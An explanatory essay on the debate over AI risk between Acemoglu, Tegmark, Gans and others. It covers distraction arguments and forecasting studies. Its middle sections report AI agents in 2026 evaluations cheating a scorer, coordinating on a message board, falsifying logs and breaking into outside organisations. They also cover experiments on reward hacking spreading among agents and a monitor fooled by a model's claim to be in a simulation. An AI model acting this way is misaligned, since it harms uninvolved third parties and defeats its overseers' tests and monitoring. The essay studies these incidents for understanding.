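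AI could weaken several of these checks. A ruler whose machines did the work of soldiers, police and workers wouldn't need anyone's cooperation, and AI surveillance could find opponents before they organized. *Power and Progress* argues that ordinary people share in progress only when they can push back. If so, a technology that ended their ability to push back could end their share for good.

The economists don't go that far. Acemoglu and colleagues write that concentrated wealth poses "steep challenges" for democratic government. Acemoglu told Lichtenberg in June that today's largest AI companies fit his description of extractive institutions, which concentrate power at the top and take value from everyone else. He also said that revolutions had followed wherever 30% or 40% of new graduates couldn't find work. A revolution would be terrible for many people, but it would also show that they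 can still resist. Antitrust cases and tax reform likewise make sense only if voters can still change the rules.

Acemoglu therefore fears a serious but reversible loss of freedom rather than an existential catastrophe, mainly because he thinks AGI is distant. Until machines can do nearly everything, including the physical work that Brooks expects robots to do badly for years, rulers will need millions of people who could refuse to help them. If AGI and capable robots came soon, Acemoglu's account of power would be a good reason to fear that the loss might be permanent.

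Better methods for controlling AI wouldn't prevent this kind of catastrophe, because the machines would be doing what their owners wanted. Such methods might even make it more likely, since a would-be dictator needs an army that will obey him.

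## Whether fear of future AI distracts from present harm

Acemoglu has long worried more about how people will use AI than about AI acting on its own. In 2021 he went further and told people to stop worrying about superintelligence.

Acemoglu (2021), in *The AI we should fear is already here*, told readers of The Washington Post to fear AI for what it already was, not for what it might become. He listed harms from the AI of the time, including lost jobs, the surveillance of Uyghurs in China and biased bail decisions. His argument runs roughly as follows:

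1. Alarm about AI focuses too much on a distant time when machines will match or exceed people.
2. Present AI does narrow tasks and is nowhere near true reasoning.
3. It is already harming workers, defendants and democracy.
4. Society and government need to oversee how companies and officials use it.
5. People should therefore recognize these costs "and stop worrying about evil super-intelligence".

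The premises give good reason to recognize the costs. They don't show that anyone should stop worrying about superintelligence, since people can usually worry about two things. That takes a further premise, and critics of the existential-risk debate have offered three:

- **Limited attention:** time and money spent on superintelligence are lost to present harms.
- **Corporate interest:** talk of superintelligence helps AI companies by making their products look powerful.
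- **Certainty:** present harms are certain, while future ones are speculative.

### Scott Alexander's reply

About a week later, the blogger Scott Alexander responded on Astral Codex Ten with *Contra Acemoglu On...Oh God, We're Doing This Again, Aren't We?* He thought the article amounted to saying that AI can't be dangerous later because it is dangerous now. He argued that nobody would dismiss the risk of famine in 2100 because climate change already contributes to wildfires, and that Acemoglu wouldn't dismiss a future economic collapse because the Dow fell 0.5% yesterday.

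Alexander is right that present danger is no evidence against later danger. But he overstated his case when he wrote that the article contained no argument against fearing superintelligence. Acemoglu's claim that AI was nowhere near true reasoning is such an argument, because it implies that superintelligence is far off. That claim has become less convincing, however. Acemoglu wrote that AI wasn't even good at language comprehension or problem-solving, but in August 2026 he acknowledged to Lichtenberg that the leading models were making real advances in comprehension and mathematics.

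The reply mostly misses the argument about limited attention, which could be sound even if superintelligence were very dangerous, just as a hospital with one operating room may have to turn away a patient who really is ill. Alexander pointed out that some research helps with both problems. Methods that reveal how a parole algorithm reaches its decisions might later reveal whether an AGI is hiding its real goals. That is a good reason not to set the two groups of researchers against each other, but it doesn't help a clerk who has lost her job. He didn't discuss corporate interest.

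Alexander's objections most weakened the argument about certainty. Acemoglu had suggested that AI's most ominous effects were on jobs, and cited his own finding that firms cut hiring by about 1% for each 1% increase in their use of AI. Alexander looked up the paper and found that it reported no detectable effect on employment or wages across whole occupations or industries.

Acemoglu was more cautious when he wrote for economists. In *Harms of AI* (Acemoglu, 2021), he acknowledged that there was "no conclusive evidence" that the costs he described were "imminent or substantial", but he thought they were worth understanding before they became hard or impossible to reverse. Tegmark gives much the same reason for acting on superintelligence before anyone has built it.

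Some present harms are certain, and Alexander agreed that the surveillance of Uyghurs was real and extremely bad. But a certain harm doesn't necessarily deserve more effort than an uncertain one, since even a small chance that AI kills everyone means a great many expected deaths.

*Big bang, low bar* criticizes a 2023 *Nature* editorial that contrasted "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" with "actual risks". The contrast assumes that existential risks aren't real, but a risk can be real before any harm has happened. A better argument for giving priority to present harms is that officials can measure them and find out whether a remedy works, whereas it would be hard to tell whether a rule against superintelligence had prevented anything.

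### Experiments on limited attention

Some experts have thought for years that stories about superintelligence crowd out other subjects. One expert interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* mentioned the "wonderful stories" in books by Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and warned that a danger that is easy to talk about isn't necessarily the greatest one.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about existential risks from AI makes people less concerned about its present harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, all American except for 1,500 Britons in the second study. Participants read five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about existential risks, immediate harms or benefits of AI. A control group read none.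 Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that differences in style wouldn't affect the results.

The headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause it by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. The table shows how the same headlines affected people's ratings of immediate harms, such as bias, misinformation and job losses. If the headlines distracted people from these harms, the ratings should have fallen.

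| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood within ten years | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood within ten years | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact if they happen | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
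| Impact if they happen | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The researchers had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with so many tests some results will look significant by chance. The adjusted p-values account for this. Only the first result in the table falls below the conventional significance threshold of 0.05, and it goes against the distraction argument.

The drop of 0.42 in the second study falls just short of statistical significance, and a drop is what we would expect if the distraction argument were right. It didn't recur in the third study, in which 4,800 participants each rated every harm instead of one from each category. The drop was probably chance, but it is a reason to state the finding less confidently than the paper's title does. In the University of Zurich's press release, Hoes said more carefully that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense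 of present problems.

The rating scales are also a poor test of whether attention is limited, because a participant can give every danger a ten. A senator, however, may have to cancel a hearing on workplace surveillance to hold one on superintelligence. Hoes and Gilardi also asked people to rank the risks, which forces a choice, but their article focuses on the ratings. Participants rated the impact of existential risks about the same as that of immediate harms, which is strange if they were thinking of human extinction.

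Reading five headlines is also only brief exposure to the subject. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience of a talk and discussion at Harvard. The median estimate of existential risk from advanced AI, if developed unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%, and people who knew less about the subject beforehand tended to change their estimates more. The study was about persuasion, so it can't show whether the audience became less worried about anything else. The results suggest that an evening's discussion can change people's estimates substantially, but nobody seems to have tested whether such exposure distracts them from present harm.

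### Attention in governments and institutions

Acemoglu's complaint was about public debate and government action, which a survey of individuals can't measure. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a September 2026 review, concludes that Hoes and Gilardi's finding is evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open whether such fear diverts funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

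Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, looked at politicians' actions. President Biden's executive order on AI dealt with bias, fraud and job losses as well as larger dangers. In 2024 California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content, and vetoed a bill aimed at catastrophic risks. They also cite evidence that public interest in AI ethics had held steady or grown and that organizations working on it still received funding. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which has an obvious interest in the answer, but anyone can check these examples.

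They are decent evidence that fear of extinction didn't push present harms off the agenda in 2023 and 2024, but they can't show what would have happened without that fear. Suppose a legislature would have held ten hearings on present harms, but alarm about superintelligence led it to hold eight, plus six on extinction. An observer would see many hearings on both subjects and not know that two had been lost. The alarm might equally have made legislators more interested in AI generally and led them to hold twelve hearings on present harms instead of ten.

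Swoboda and colleagues accept that there can be trade-offs. Someone worried about bias may want developers to clean up their training data, while someone worried about a takeover may think this achieves nothing. But people with these two concerns can also help each other politically, as they did in the coalition behind the Pro-Human AI Declaration.

### Whether the fear serves AI companies

Acemoglu made the argument about corporate interest in his column *The AI safety debate is all wrong* (Oman Observer, 2024). He wrote that some of the talk about superintelligence is hype, which helps the industry attract talent and investment. He also argued that the more people discuss how such a machine might behave, the more they think it is about to arrive.

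An essay in Undark asks why "Dr. Frankenstein is holding the pitchfork", and suggests that drawing attention to a hypothetical threat is a much smaller burden for AI companies than fixing the harm they already do. *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (O'Sullivan, 2025) criticizes technology leaders who present superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can make it safe. Tegmark, who wants to ban superintelligence, makes almost the same criticism of these leaders.

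Swoboda and colleagues doubt that fear of AI attracted investment. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation. They also point out that tobacco and energy companies usually played down the dangers of their products. In 2024 whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to stop employees from warning regulators about safety. That would be odd if the company wanted to advertise the dangers of its technology.

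This isn't a contradiction, though, because a company could enjoy publicity about a vague danger decades away and still hide a specific one that might soon prompt an inspection. So the argument may well describe some executives, at least in 2023, when talking about extinction had few consequences for them. It fits less well now that Sanders and Casar have cited the danger in a bill with prison terms of up to 20 years.

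The executives' motives don't determine whether the danger is real. A company that sells burglar alarms profits from fear of burglars, but burglars do exist. The argument is a reason to discount what the heads of AI companies say about superintelligence and to look for evidence from people with no financial stake in AI.

### How Acemoglu's wording changed

In 2023 Acemoglu signed the letter calling for a six-month pause. That year he also told the Richmond Fed's magazine Econ Focus that arguments about long-term threats "really confuse the debate" (quoted on the Japanese blog himaginary, 2023). He said he wasn't worried about AGI taking over humanity and partly blamed Hollywood for the idea.

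In the 2024 column, Acemoglu gave a new reason to focus on risks other than AGI, one that would apply even if AGI were coming. He asked readers to imagine that it arrives in some year T, perhaps 2040, and to consider the year before. AI would already be extremely capable but still under human control, so some "Corporation X" could use it to destroy democracy, even if the later AGI were perfectly aligned.

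That is a strong argument for restraining companies as well as machines, but it doesn't show that the machines need less attention. A danger that comes first isn't necessarily worse, and a society that survived Corporation X in 2039 would still face AGI in 2040. Acemoglu also assumed that AI wouldn't act for itself before T, and said that if it did, T should be the day it began. Given the break-ins by AI agents in 2026, someone could argue that T has already come, although "self-acting" is too vague to settle the question.

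In a February 2025 column, which The Jakarta Post reprinted as *Will we squander the AI opportunity* (2025), he wrote that the risk was "not only (or even mainly)" that superintelligent machines would someday rule over us. By writing "not only", he allowed that such rule is part of the risk, which is hard to reconcile with telling people to stop worrying about it. Eight months later he signed the call to prohibit superintelligence.

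By August 2026, Acemoglu was complaining about the tone of the whole debate, telling Lichtenberg that social media had created "a tendency to escalate everything, because that gets attention". Alexander had accused him of something similar in 2021, guessing that he had brought up superintelligence mainly to get more readers for an article about other things.

In October 2026 Acemoglu warned against equating the broad problem of whose interests AI serves with "the more urgent challenge of preventing superintelligent rogue AI". He added that both certainly matter and need different responses. He states "more urgent" as his own judgment, though it may partly reflect that of AI company leaders, whose fears he had just described. Gans noticed that the article raises the question of whose objectives AI should follow, but most of its answer is about rogue agents.

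Here Acemoglu concedes Alexander's main point, that people can take both dangers seriously. He no longer tells people to stop worrying about superintelligence, and he now ranks preventing a rogue one as more urgent than the problem he has spent years writing about. But a more urgent problem isn't necessarily a larger one.

He has conceded much less to Tegmark, because he still blames the agents' behavior on bad training and doubts that well-trained models would escape. He has also kept a milder form of the argument about attention. He no longer says fear of rogue AI is misplaced, but he worries that once people have dealt with rogue AI, they will think they have dealt with AI's effects on society.

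## Two readings of the 2026 AI agent break-ins

Acemoglu wrote his October article in response to a series of break-ins by AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic. During hacking exercises meant to measure their skills, the agents got into the computers of organizations that had no part in the tests. Tegmark sees the break-ins as an early warning about machines with goals of their own, while Acemoglu blames the way companies train their models. The companies and outside investigators have published enough detail to check parts of both explanations.

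### What OpenAI's agents did

In mid-July 2026 Hugging Face announced that it had detected an intrusion and suspected an AI agent. OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that two of its most capable models were responsible, according to NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*. Later that month Tegmark described a single agent, but the event turned out to be much larger. On August 26 OpenAI published a 37-page technical report, and the research organizations METR and Redwood Research published their own 91-page analysis, as Fortune (2026) reported.

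The outside investigators, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), explain in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a program through a particular weakness and bring back a secret string of characters, called a flag. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation. It mistakenly gave some of them impossible tasks.

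Many of those agents looked for a way to cheat and, in doing so, discovered that other agents were running at the same time. One of them set up a message board, which about 1,200 agents used over the next five days to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours they could produce the flags without solving the tasks, but they wrongly thought the automated scorer would also read their logs and reject any flag obtained by cheating. Hundreds then worked on ways to fool the scorer, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to look for clues about how the scorer worked.

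In their written reasoning, the agents recognized that the attack was outside their task and unethical. They joined because they expected the research on cheating to be widely useful and were generally inclined to help their "peers". Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack quickly took part. Acemoglu quotes one agent's log: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Agents also experimented with falsifying their own logs. Wijk and colleagues found successful falsification, all of it small-scale, in about 7% of the logs they evaluated.

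Some agents ran experiments that could ruin their own chances to get information for the others. They often gave up little by doing this, even though it looks like self-sacrifice. The recruiters looked for agents that had almost used up their budget, and told at least one that it had no score left to lose.

The investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and mostly studied the week from July 7 to July 13. Earlier incidents during training were outside their scope. OpenAI didn't pay them. It could remove confidential information from their written account, but they wrote that any important removals were marked.

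### What Anthropic's models did

Anthropic reviewed its own records and reported three similar incidents on July 30 in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic later found a fourth. In all four, a Claude model had to retrieve a flag from a fictional target. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but a setup error had left it connected.

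- Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software on a public site. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model went on to enter a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with a name like the fictional target's, copied user data in bulk and deleted records.
- An internal research model broke into outside accounts, but stopped when it recognized that they were real.
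- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to abandon its task.

Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had often written that the internet they could reach was a simulation. It withdrew that explanation in September after a longer investigation. It now blames "biased reasoning", in which a model interprets evidence to justify continuing, and "recklessness", a willingness to cause harm to finish a task.

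The best evidence for this comes from reruns of the Mythos 5 case. Researchers restarted the model partway through and edited what it had seen to make it clearer that the systems were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but still attacked, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model may have stopped by chance, since it usually continued when researchers reran it.

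Anthropic found no coordination between agents, no concealment and no goal beyond the assigned exercise. It was assessing its own products, and METR has agreed to investigate independently. Such behavior has also occurred without a setup error. In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorized actions online, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

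People at the AI companies had reason to expect trouble. In May, METR had published 44 cases in which agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI deliberately acted against their users' intentions, The Decoder reported. Some of the agents had tried to hide what they had done.

### A canary or a car without brakes

Tegmark told Democracy Now! that chatbots that only answer questions were "so yesterday". He thinks people should see the most advanced AI as "an alien type of being" that can have its own goals and pursue them in the world. That is why he calls the break-in a "canary in the coal mine", although it did limited harm.

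Acemoglu's explanation begins with reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for scoring highly. The score may measure user approval, time spent with a product, completed tasks or success on a benchmark. These measure what people want only imperfectly, so a model can raise its score by flattering users or cheating on a test. Acemoglu calls the result "distorted intelligence".

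He also suspects that companies make the problem worse by repeatedly retraining one large model for coding, law, mathematics and other work. The model may "overfit", meaning it learns the quirks of a measure instead of the skill the measure is meant to capture. Each new skill could then distort the model's behavior elsewhere. He admits that nobody can be sure, because the models are complex and opaque.

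In a Norwegian version of the article, Agenda Magasin's *Vi har bygget en motor* (2026), he compares the AI in the Hugging Face attack to a car. Most people, he writes, think it was a supercar that has developed a will of its own and wants to take the wheel from an inferior driver. He thinks it may have been a car with a good engine whose steering and brakes don't work. His distrust of such metrics dates back at least to *How AI Fails Us*, in which Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues criticized the industry for treating intelligence as autonomy and for optimizing artificial measures of how well machines replicate people.

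Outside experts are divided too. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, told Scientific American that the agent did what people asked and found its way out by cheating, but hadn't run amok. His view is close to Acemoglu's and to Wiener's old warning about machines that obey too literally. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the attack "a major warning shot" and possibly the last one people will get.

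Brooks doesn't seem to have commented publicly on the break-ins. His warning about suitcase words would apply to both Tegmark's "goals" and Anthropic's "recklessness", since these words describe human behavior and may mean something different when applied to a machine.

### What each explanation predicts

Despite their different metaphors, Tegmark and Acemoglu both expect more capable models to cause more trouble in the near future if companies keep training models as they do now. Acemoglu compares current models to a house of cards that becomes more likely to collapse as people demand more from it.

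But they expect different kinds of trouble. A brittle model should fail erratically, and training it for one job should sometimes make it worse at another. The machine Tegmark fears would get better at whatever it was pursuing. The attack on Hugging Face supports him somewhat, because hundreds of agents divided up the work and did what one agent probably couldn't have done alone. However, the agents had misunderstood how the scorer worked, and their cooperation sometimes turned into conflict.

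The bigger disagreement is about what would happen if companies trained and monitored their models better. Acemoglu expects people to stay in control, while Tegmark expects control to become harder as models become more capable than the people overseeing them. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 exercise in a simulation, that model was willing to do something severely harmful about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The lower rate favors Acemoglu's view, although 30% is still alarming. Both newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that the setting was simulated, so the result may not apply to real systems.

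Anthropic also searched its training for the source of the biased reasoning. The behavior appeared during reinforcement learning but didn't become more common as training went on, which is evidence against Acemoglu's explanation, at least for this fault. Adding training aimed at good conduct reduced the behavior, which supports his remedy. But Anthropic wrote that monitoring models and stopping them from gaming their training both get harder as models advance. If so, training might have to keep improving just to stop the risk from growing.

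### Gans's reply to Acemoglu

Acemoglu explained on Twitter why he contrasts distorted intelligence with superintelligence. He wrote that plants and insects pursue goals with little outside direction, but that nobody considers this intelligence. He considers intelligence general, holistic and usually well adapted to its surroundings. An agent that attacks a company to pass a test is poorly adapted, so he sees it as less intelligent than its abilities suggest.

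Gans answered that a system can be both, and that AI safety researchers have traditionally feared exactly this. His example was the paper-clip machine, which Brooks dismisses.

Part of the dispute is about what "superintelligent" means. Acemoglu's definition excludes a badly distorted system, but the Future of Life Institute's doesn't, because it only requires a system to outperform people at cognitive tasks. Changing the definition wouldn't make such a system any safer, so Gans has the stronger argument here.

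He also disagrees with the idea that AI has a mind of its own, which he associates with science fiction such as HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. In machine learning, somebody always chooses what the system will optimize, and so builds their preferences into it. This usefully corrects Tegmark's talk of alien beings, but it is incomplete, because people at OpenAI chose the test and the scorer without choosing an attack on Hugging Face.

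### Experiments on cheating among agents

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, November 2026) reported 17 experiments with 20,111 agents from six leading models. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. The agents were given programming problems in which one test was wrong, so every correct program failed it. An honest agent could submit a correct program anyway or report the faulty test. Cheating meant writing code to produce the wrong answer the test expected, which the instructions forbade.

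Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. When it worked alone, it cheated 7% of the time. In teams whose members could read one another's earlier submissions, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before there were any submissions to read. Vaid traced the higher rate to a sentence telling the agents that the system accepted code that passed the visible tests. Lone agents with that sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents without it cheated in 4 of 68.

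Once an accepted cheat was in the team's record, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting the cheat only partly prevented this. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated.

These results support Acemoglu's claim that agents will break a rule to satisfy a flawed measure. They also suggest that his account is incomplete, because agents copied cheats that the measure had rejected. Vaid thinks agents may take an accepted cheat as permission, while any visible cheat also shows them a method that works. An agent on OpenAI's message board had a method and hundreds of peers using it.

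The experiments offer less support for the idea that agents carry a goal from one task to the next. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on a second problem in the same conversation 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread from neighbor to neighbor on the first problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second. Whether an agent cheated seems to have depended mostly on what it could see at the time.

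This is only partly reassuring. A company that tested GPT-5.6 Luna alone would have seen it cheat about one time in 14 and might have thought it was well trained. Monitoring can also fail if it catches a cheat but leaves it where other agents can read it. Warnings from honest agents helped, but mainly when they came early. After a warning, 20% of agents copied a cheat that had no label, while 82% copied one that the system had already accepted.

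Models differed widely. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. A second study, *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026), found that two Claude models never cheated, while GPT-5.6 Sol and Google's Gemini almost always did, whatever their peers did. A model from the Chinese company DeepSeek cheated 78.3% of the time when its peer was silent, 98.3% when a dishonest peer sent it a message and 45.0% when an honest peer did.

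Differences this large suggest that training matters a lot, as Acemoglu thinks. But neither study changed a model's training to measure the effect. The ranking of models may also depend on the test; Vaid notes that other researchers found an earlier Claude model copying cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. The experiments can't show whether a much more capable model would be easier or harder to keep honest, which is what Tegmark and Acemoglu most need to know.

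### Narrow domains and controllable tools

Acemoglu wants companies to use simpler measures that are harder to game, and to confine models to clearly defined domains such as legal work. He thinks a realistic way to confine them is to build applications that use only some of a large model's abilities. He also thinks people shouldn't rely on the models until they are safe enough to use. Tegmark wants AI to remain a tool under human control, often called "tool AI", and would enforce this through his "FDA for AI" and a ban on recursive self-improvement.

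Both men would keep useful AI for medicine, translation and similar work, and both signed the call to prohibit superintelligence. But they would set different limits on AI. The table applies their proposals to four kinds of system. Neither man has discussed every case, so some entries are inferences.

| System | Would Acemoglu permit it? | Would Tegmark permit it? |
|---|---|---|
| A translation program | Yes | Yes, after light checks |
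| A program that only designs DNA | Probably, if its measures were hard to game | Only with strong evidence that it was safe |
| A general agent for many kinds of office work | Not until companies trained it better | Yes, if its developer could show that it was safe |
| An AI system that builds its own successor | Unclear, since AI research could count as a domain | No |

Acemoglu draws the line based on how broad a system is, and Tegmark draws it based on how much harm the system could do and whether people can control it. A narrow system can still be very dangerous. OpenAI's agents were working in a clearly defined domain, hacking, so a limit on domains might not have stopped them.

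A measure that was harder to game might not have helped either, on its own. The agents already had a way to produce the flags, and attacked Hugging Face because they thought the scorer was too strict to accept them. Giving them tasks they could do, or an acceptable way to report that a task was impossible, might have helped more. Anthropic believes its own incidents wouldn't have happened if the tests had really been cut off from the internet. But isolation is getting harder to guarantee, and researchers told Axios that better security controls alone wouldn't prevent more incidents like the one at Hugging Face.

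Gans calls Acemoglu's remedy "walls on use" and objects that it would slow discovery and leave experiments to a few approved organizations. He argues that if governments and companies had followed this approach from the start, most people would never have used AI and start-ups would have had no chance. He admits to a personal interest, since his own start-up's product would probably have been kept off the market. He also finds the remedy inconsistent with Acemoglu's latest book, which criticizes governments for applying top-down engineering to people.

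Someone would also have to decide where the walls go. Acemoglu argued in the same series of posts that the direction of AI is too important to leave to experts, so democratic institutions should decide it. This answers the objection about who has authority, but voters could still choose walls that block useful experiments.

Gans would rather deal with AI's faults as they appear, as societies do with people's faults. The 2026 incidents partly support this approach. They did limited damage, and Anthropic then added tests for the behavior and built monitors that reliably caught it in trials. But another Anthropic monitor, which reads a model's reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because it accepted the model's claim to be in a simulation. The comparison with people also understates the risk from AI, since a dishonest employee can't usually recruit hundreds of colleagues in a day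 or two. Learning from mistakes is still a sensible policy for break-ins like these, but it doesn't protect against a first mistake that people can't undo.

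## What debates and forecasting studies show about such disagreements

The exchange between Acemoglu and Gans clarified their disagreement but didn't resolve it, and most arguments about AI risk have the same result. Some audiences change their minds a little, but specialists who argued with one another for two months hardly changed theirs, and researchers have tried to find out why.

### Discussions at MIT

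In August 2017, Tegmark and the MIT neuroscientist Matt Wilson discussed the ethics of AI at an event run by the MIT-based Center for Brains, Minds and Machines. According to the center's *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), they talked about predictability, moral decisions, legal liability and the effects of "super" intelligence on society. In March 2018, Brooks joined a panel on intelligence and society with Joichi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab (MIT News, *MIT Intelligence Quest kicks off*). The Singju Post's *AI Snake Oil* records an April 2025 event at which Acemoglu talked with Arvind Narayanan, the Princeton computer scientist who compares AI to electricity.

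These discussions had no motion or vote. Acemoglu and Narayanan already agreed that institutions slow AI down, so they were not obvious opponents. The professors' clearest concessions have come in arguments with people outside MIT. Acemoglu, for example, told Cowen that he would raise his productivity estimate slightly.

### Arguments before an audience

At the Munk Debate in Toronto on June 22, 2023, Tegmark and Yoshua Bengio defended the motion that "AI research and development poses an existential threat". Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute opposed it.

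Tegmark and Bengio argued that people need to take existential risk from AI seriously. As a commenter on *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* remembered it, Mitchell thought the risk unlikely and called talk of it "ungrounded speculation", partly because people had exaggerated such fears before.

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) reconstructs LeCun's reasoning from his interview on Lex Fridman's podcast. He expects superintelligence to arrive gradually, so engineers can add safeguards along the way, as they did with turbojets over several decades. He also thinks that people could use good AI systems against any that went rogue, and that nobody has much reason to give a machine the desire to dominate. Tegmark usually answers the first point by arguing that trial and error stops working once a single accident could kill everyone.

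Before the debate, 67% of the audience supported the motion and 33% opposed it, according to *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*. The organizer, Munk Debates (2023), reported that only 3% had changed their opinions by the end. According to the blog Global Nerdy, LeCun and Mitchell won with a gain of 4%. By either figure, they won even though almost two-thirds of the audience still disagreed with them.

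If these figures are net changes, they may understate how many people switched, because 10% could have moved one way and 7% the other. The motion also sets no threshold for how likely a danger must be to count as a threat, so two people who both put the chance of catastrophe at 5% could vote on opposite sides.

The Harvard audience surveyed in March 2026 became somewhat more concerned. People chose from seven ranges, and 61% chose the same one both times. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this overstates the shift because the middle answer moved up by just one range.

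*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that, after a talk, nine of the 15 people who had known a little about the subject raised their estimates of the risk and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. Nate Soares, who gave the talk, also co-wrote the study, and ten experts are too few to establish a trend. Still, a professor who has argued about AI for years has probably heard most of the arguments already, and so has less reason than a newcomer to change their estimate.

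### How to find and measure a crux

People often name a crux without working out how much its answer would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to improve forecasts, measures this as the "value of information". In its example, a hypothetical person named Eve puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 3% and the chance that a cyberattack will kill or injure at least 100 people before 2030 at 15%. If such an attack happened, her estimate of catastrophe would still be 3%, so the question has no value of information for her, however serious the attack would be.

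To compare two people, researchers need to know how likely each thinks a "yes" is, and what each would believe after a "yes" and after a "no". Suppose the question is whether testers will find by 2030 that AI can copy itself and avoid being shut down (the figures are made up):

| | Chance of catastrophe now | Chance of a "yes" | Estimate after "yes" | Estimate after "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worried person | 20% | 50% | 25% | 15% |
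| Skeptic | 1% | 10% | 5.5% | 0.5% |

Each person's conditional estimates, weighted by their probabilities, must average to that person's overall estimate. The skeptic's do, because 0.1 × 5.5% + 0.9 × 0.5% = 1%. The worried person can expect to change their estimate by five points and the skeptic by 0.9 points, so the question is informative for both.

The answer may not bring them together, though. A "no" would narrow the gap between them from 19 points to 14.5, but a "yes" would widen it to 19.5 because both would become more worried. Someone who wants to reduce a disagreement therefore has to estimate both how much each person would learn from a question and how much it would narrow the gap.

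### Why two months of argument changed so little

The institute used such measures in a study it ran in April and May 2023 and published in 2024. It recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 skeptics. The worried participants were all experts in relevant fields. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, and others in the effective altruism movement had recommended them. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments, and the other two were experts in relevant fields.

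The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an eight-week project in which skeptics and people worried about AI risk read, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on this and the median worried participant 31. The worried group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the skeptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many participants said the arguments in the project weren't what changed their estimates.

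Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the gap. Different expectations about the next few years don't explain much of it either. The researchers looked for questions that would mostly have answers by 2030. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Learning the answer would close only about 1.2 of the 22.7 percentage points between a typical pair from opposite groups, or 5% of the gap.

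Otherwise, the two groups mostly wanted to know different things. The worried participants' best questions were about alignment, while the skeptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power in harmful ways. AI's near-term economic effects did not seem to be a strong crux for either group, so learning whether Acemoglu's productivity forecast was right might do little to settle the argument about extinction.

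Answering several questions could narrow the disagreement more than answering one, but the combined effect isn't simply the sum of the individual effects. If AI learns to copy itself, it is probably also better at hacking, so discovering that it is better at hacking would then be less surprising.

These forecasts are now more than three years old, but most of the questions don't resolve until 2030, and no official resolutions have come to light. The 2026 break-ins are relevant to the question about METR, and the skeptics had said that real demonstrations would persuade them more than theory. But breaking into Hugging Face isn't the same as an AI copying itself and avoiding shutdown. It is too early to say that either group was right.

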